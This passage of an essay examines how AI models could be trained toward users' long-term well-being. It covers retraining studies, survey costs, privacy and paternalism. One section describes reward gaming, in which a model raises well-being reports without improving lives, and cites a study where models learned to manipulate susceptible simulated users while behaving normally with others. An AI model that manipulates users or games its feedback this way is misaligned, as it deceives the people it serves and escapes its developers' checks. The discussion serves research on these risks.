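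Anderson and colleagues also describe a signal that would be easier to collect. Raters or another model could score each response for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting someone to consider another person's view, or offering sympathy without endorsing a plan. These features resemble the standards Tan and colleagues have in mind, except that researchers would check them against how people's lives later went.

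### Steps that developers and researchers have tried

Developers of recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees, have tried some of these steps. Tan and colleagues note that many papers in the field assume that whatever people are most likely to engage with is what they find most rewarding. YouTube said in 2021 that it also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would give. But these viewers are rating a video, so their answers are closer to ratings of a chatbot's answer than to reports about their lives.

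*PRISM-X* examined fitting language models to users' own ratings of conversations they had just had. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) instead retrained models towards answers that offer information or options for the user to weigh, which they think serve people better in the long run. They were concerned about people who ask an assistant to settle personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. They call an answer oracular if it supplies the judgement, decision or wording itself.

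Researchers collected 6,821 training prompts to which a model had given an oracular answer, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write a less directive answer to each. They then trained four small open models to give answers more like the new ones, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

Cheng and colleagues showed 198 paid participants ten prompts each, with one answer from the original model and one from the retrained model for every prompt. They asked one group which answer they preferred, and the other which they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves and reach their own interpretation.

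| Question | Share who chose the retrained answer | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | 46% | 0.006 |
| Which would you prefer if you wanted to work it out yourself? | 53% | 0.048 |

The result supports the idea that people judge answers differently when they have a longer-term aim in mind. A developer who used the first question would train the model back towards directive answers, while one who used the second would keep the shift away from them.

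However, 53 percent is a small majority, given that the question described almost exactly what the model had been retrained to do. The p-value of 0.048 is also probably too low, since the test treats ten choices by one person as if ten people had made them. The participants read prompts from datasets rather than asking their own questions, and nobody followed up with them. So the experiment shows that developers can change how directive a model is and that some people will like the change, but not that the change improved anyone's life.

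Cheng and colleagues also scored the retrained models with an existing reward model, and the least directive models got the lowest scores. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, for example, which this kind of reward model scores as less helpful. A company that combined a well-being signal with its usual reward model would have to decide how large a drop in the usual score to accept.

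#### Whether training has to change

Telling a model that the user wanted to figure the matter out for themselves made its answers less directive by about as much as retraining did. This supports the view that companies should leave training alone and add settings to the product. Anderson and colleagues reply that such settings will constantly have to counteract the model's training to win approval, and that later updates may gradually weaken them. The experiment didn't test this, so for now an instruction looks like an easy and reasonable place to start.

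An instruction requires somebody to know what the user wants. When Cheng and colleagues let the models guess, the three commercial models assumed about half the time or more that the user wanted a fast answer. Users may not know either. Of 52 people who let the researchers classify their past conversations, only 12 had correctly named their most common way of using AI for personal questions, and people tended to underestimate how often they asked it to judge or decide for them. After receiving feedback on their use, 23 said they used AI more than they would like and 25 said they used it about the right amount. The feedback had labelled requests to judge or decide "Tell me what to think or do", an unflattering description that may have encouraged some of the regret.

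### What the signal costs

A researcher who wants to know whether one assistant leaves people better off than another can work out in advance how many people to ask. For a difference of d standard deviations, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). If d is 0.1, which is about the effect that two weeks without AI had on loneliness, n is about 1,570 people in each group, or 3,140 in all. A similar calculation shows that detecting a 55 percent preference for one answer takes about 780 comparisons.

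These numbers understate the gap in cost. Cheng and colleagues paid participants $2 for ten comparisons, so 780 comparisons would cost about $156 and could be done in an afternoon. If a developer paid 3,140 people $5 each, to take a hypothetical figure, to answer surveys before and after, it would cost $15,700, about a hundred times as much, and the results would take months. If only 28 percent of people replied to the later survey, as in Anthropic's study of Claude users, the developer would have to enrol about 11,000 people to get 3,140 replies.

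There are ways to spend less:

- The developer can subtract what each person's first answer predicts. If the two answers correlate 0.59, as life satisfaction did over two weeks in Krueger and Schkade's study, this cuts the number needed to about 1,020 per group. The saving would probably be smaller after several months.
- A question closer to the advice should show a larger effect. If d is 0.3, about 175 people per group are enough.
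- A value model can use one set of surveys to score many later conversations, until the users or the assistant change enough to make it unreliable.

A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily afford $15,700, but the cost adds up because developers compare many versions of a model. They often make these comparisons over days, and would have to wait months to learn whether each version helped. It therefore seems realistic to use well-being reports to check a few major versions and to validate cheaper signals, but much less realistic to use them as the main training signal.

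### A model that changes the answers

A model trained to raise reported well-being could learn to change people's reports without improving their lives. Reports are easier to change, and optimisation tends to favour the easier way to raise a score. Gabriel mentions an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which circled to collect points and never finished the race.

Suppose Ruth's reported well-being score is the sum of how well she is doing and how generously she scores it. One assistant helps her arrange to work from home twice a week, which improves how she is doing by 0.3 points. Another keeps reminding her how many people would envy her garden, which makes her score 0.5 points more generous without changing her life or feelings. A developer who sees only the reports will train the model to give the reminders.

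The assistant could also raise well-being scores by lowering users' ambitions, or by acting as a friend they don't want to disappoint. Governments judged by a happiness index have a similar incentive, but an assistant talks privately with each user and can adapt to what raises that user's score.

A related study gives some evidence for this worry. In 2024 Micah Carroll, one of Tan's co-authors, and other researchers trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the minority of users on whom manipulation worked and behaved normally with the rest, so an average over all users would not have revealed the problem. The feedback was approval of a conversation, so the study doesn't show whether a delayed report is harder to manipulate. A delay should help against tricks that wear off, such as flattery, but not against lasting changes in what someone expects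 from life.

Developers could make manipulation easier to detect by checking users' reports against other evidence. They could ask users' friends, as Levitt did, or look at what users did later. Calibration questions could show whether users of one assistant had started to score more generously than users of another. An outside body could run the survey instead of the assistant. Each check works only if developers keep its results out of training, because training a model on friends' answers would reward it for influencing what users tell their friends.

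### Missing answers and private data

People who are doing badly may stop using the assistant or ignore the survey. The average score then rises although nobody is better off, just as a national survey's average would rise if it left out prisons and care homes. A model trained on that average would be rewarded for driving unhappy people away. Developers can reduce the problem by randomly assigning people to different assistants, counting those who leave each one, and paying extra to reach a sample of those who don't reply. If many more people leave one group than the other, the developer shouldn't train on the difference in their scores.

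Crediting particular responses also requires linking people's survey answers about their lives to their conversations with the assistant. Some of these conversations will be about illness, marriage or money, so the combined data would be more sensitive than either part. Anderson and colleagues accept that the surveys could lead to intrusive data collection, but argue that companies already train on signals such as engagement, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. They call for signals that are opt-in, minimal and privacy-preserving.

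The 52 people in the study by Cheng and colleagues sent the researchers labels for their messages, such as "asks for a decision", but not the text. Researchers could use labels like these to evaluate whether one version of an assistant makes people more reliant than another. The labels are much less useful for training a reward model, which has to learn from the wording of the responses.

Making a well-being mode opt-in creates another difficulty, because people who volunteer for it and agree to share their data will differ from those who don't. For instance, they may be more likely to enjoy being challenged. Their results could be a poor guide to how the same assistant would affect everyone else. This is a good reason not to make the mode the default based on those results.

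### Pushback that users didn't ask for

An assistant that challenges Ruth's plans for the sake of her future well-being could be paternalistic in the same way as a government that taxes her house. Anderson and colleagues answer that users choose the mode, can see its aims, get a short reason for any pushback, and can overrule it or switch it off. If Ruth replies that she knows about the drive and wants the garden anyway, the assistant should help her buy the house. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish a user who authorises a system to hold her to her own longer-term goals from a company that sets those goals for her.

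These conditions remove most of the objection, since a user who can leave at any time has lost no options. But Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels still steer people, and a button marked "well-being" implies that the other modes are bad for you. The right to overrule is also a problem for someone like Dan, who wants to quit smoking but gives in when tempted, because he will switch the coach off when he most needs it. He could agree in advance to a day's delay before a switch takes effect, which would still leave the decision with him.

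Many people seem to want some guidance. When Cheng and colleagues asked 52 participants how an AI system should answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own judgement, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. But an assistant that challenges people doesn't necessarily make them more independent. The researchers also analysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked regularly to a flattering, a challenging or a balanced assistant. Requests for the assistant to judge, decide or write on the user's behalf made up 5.4 percent of messages to the flattering assistant, 5.5 percent to the challenging one and 4.4 percent to the balanced one. People who talked to the challenging assistant increasingly asked it to judge whether they were right, so a coach trained to disagree could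 become another authority that users consult.

Users can consent to an aim only if the company states it. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it didn't judge ChatGPT by how long people spent on it and cared more about whether they got what they came for, though it did look at whether they came back. Like other choices, coming back may not show that a user benefited, since a user who had become dependent would also come back often. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid encouraging reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. This is close to Haybron and Tiberius's standard because it refers to the person's own considered view, but the model has to guess that view.

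Both are statements of intent, and outsiders can't tell from them what a company rewards in training. Anderson and colleagues want companies that market a well-being mode to disclose whether they optimise it for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. They also want companies to repeat the same tests after each major update and publish how often the model endorses or challenges users. Without this information, Ruth could switch on a mode marketed as serving her long-term interests and be unable to tell whether the company had trained it only to keep her talking.
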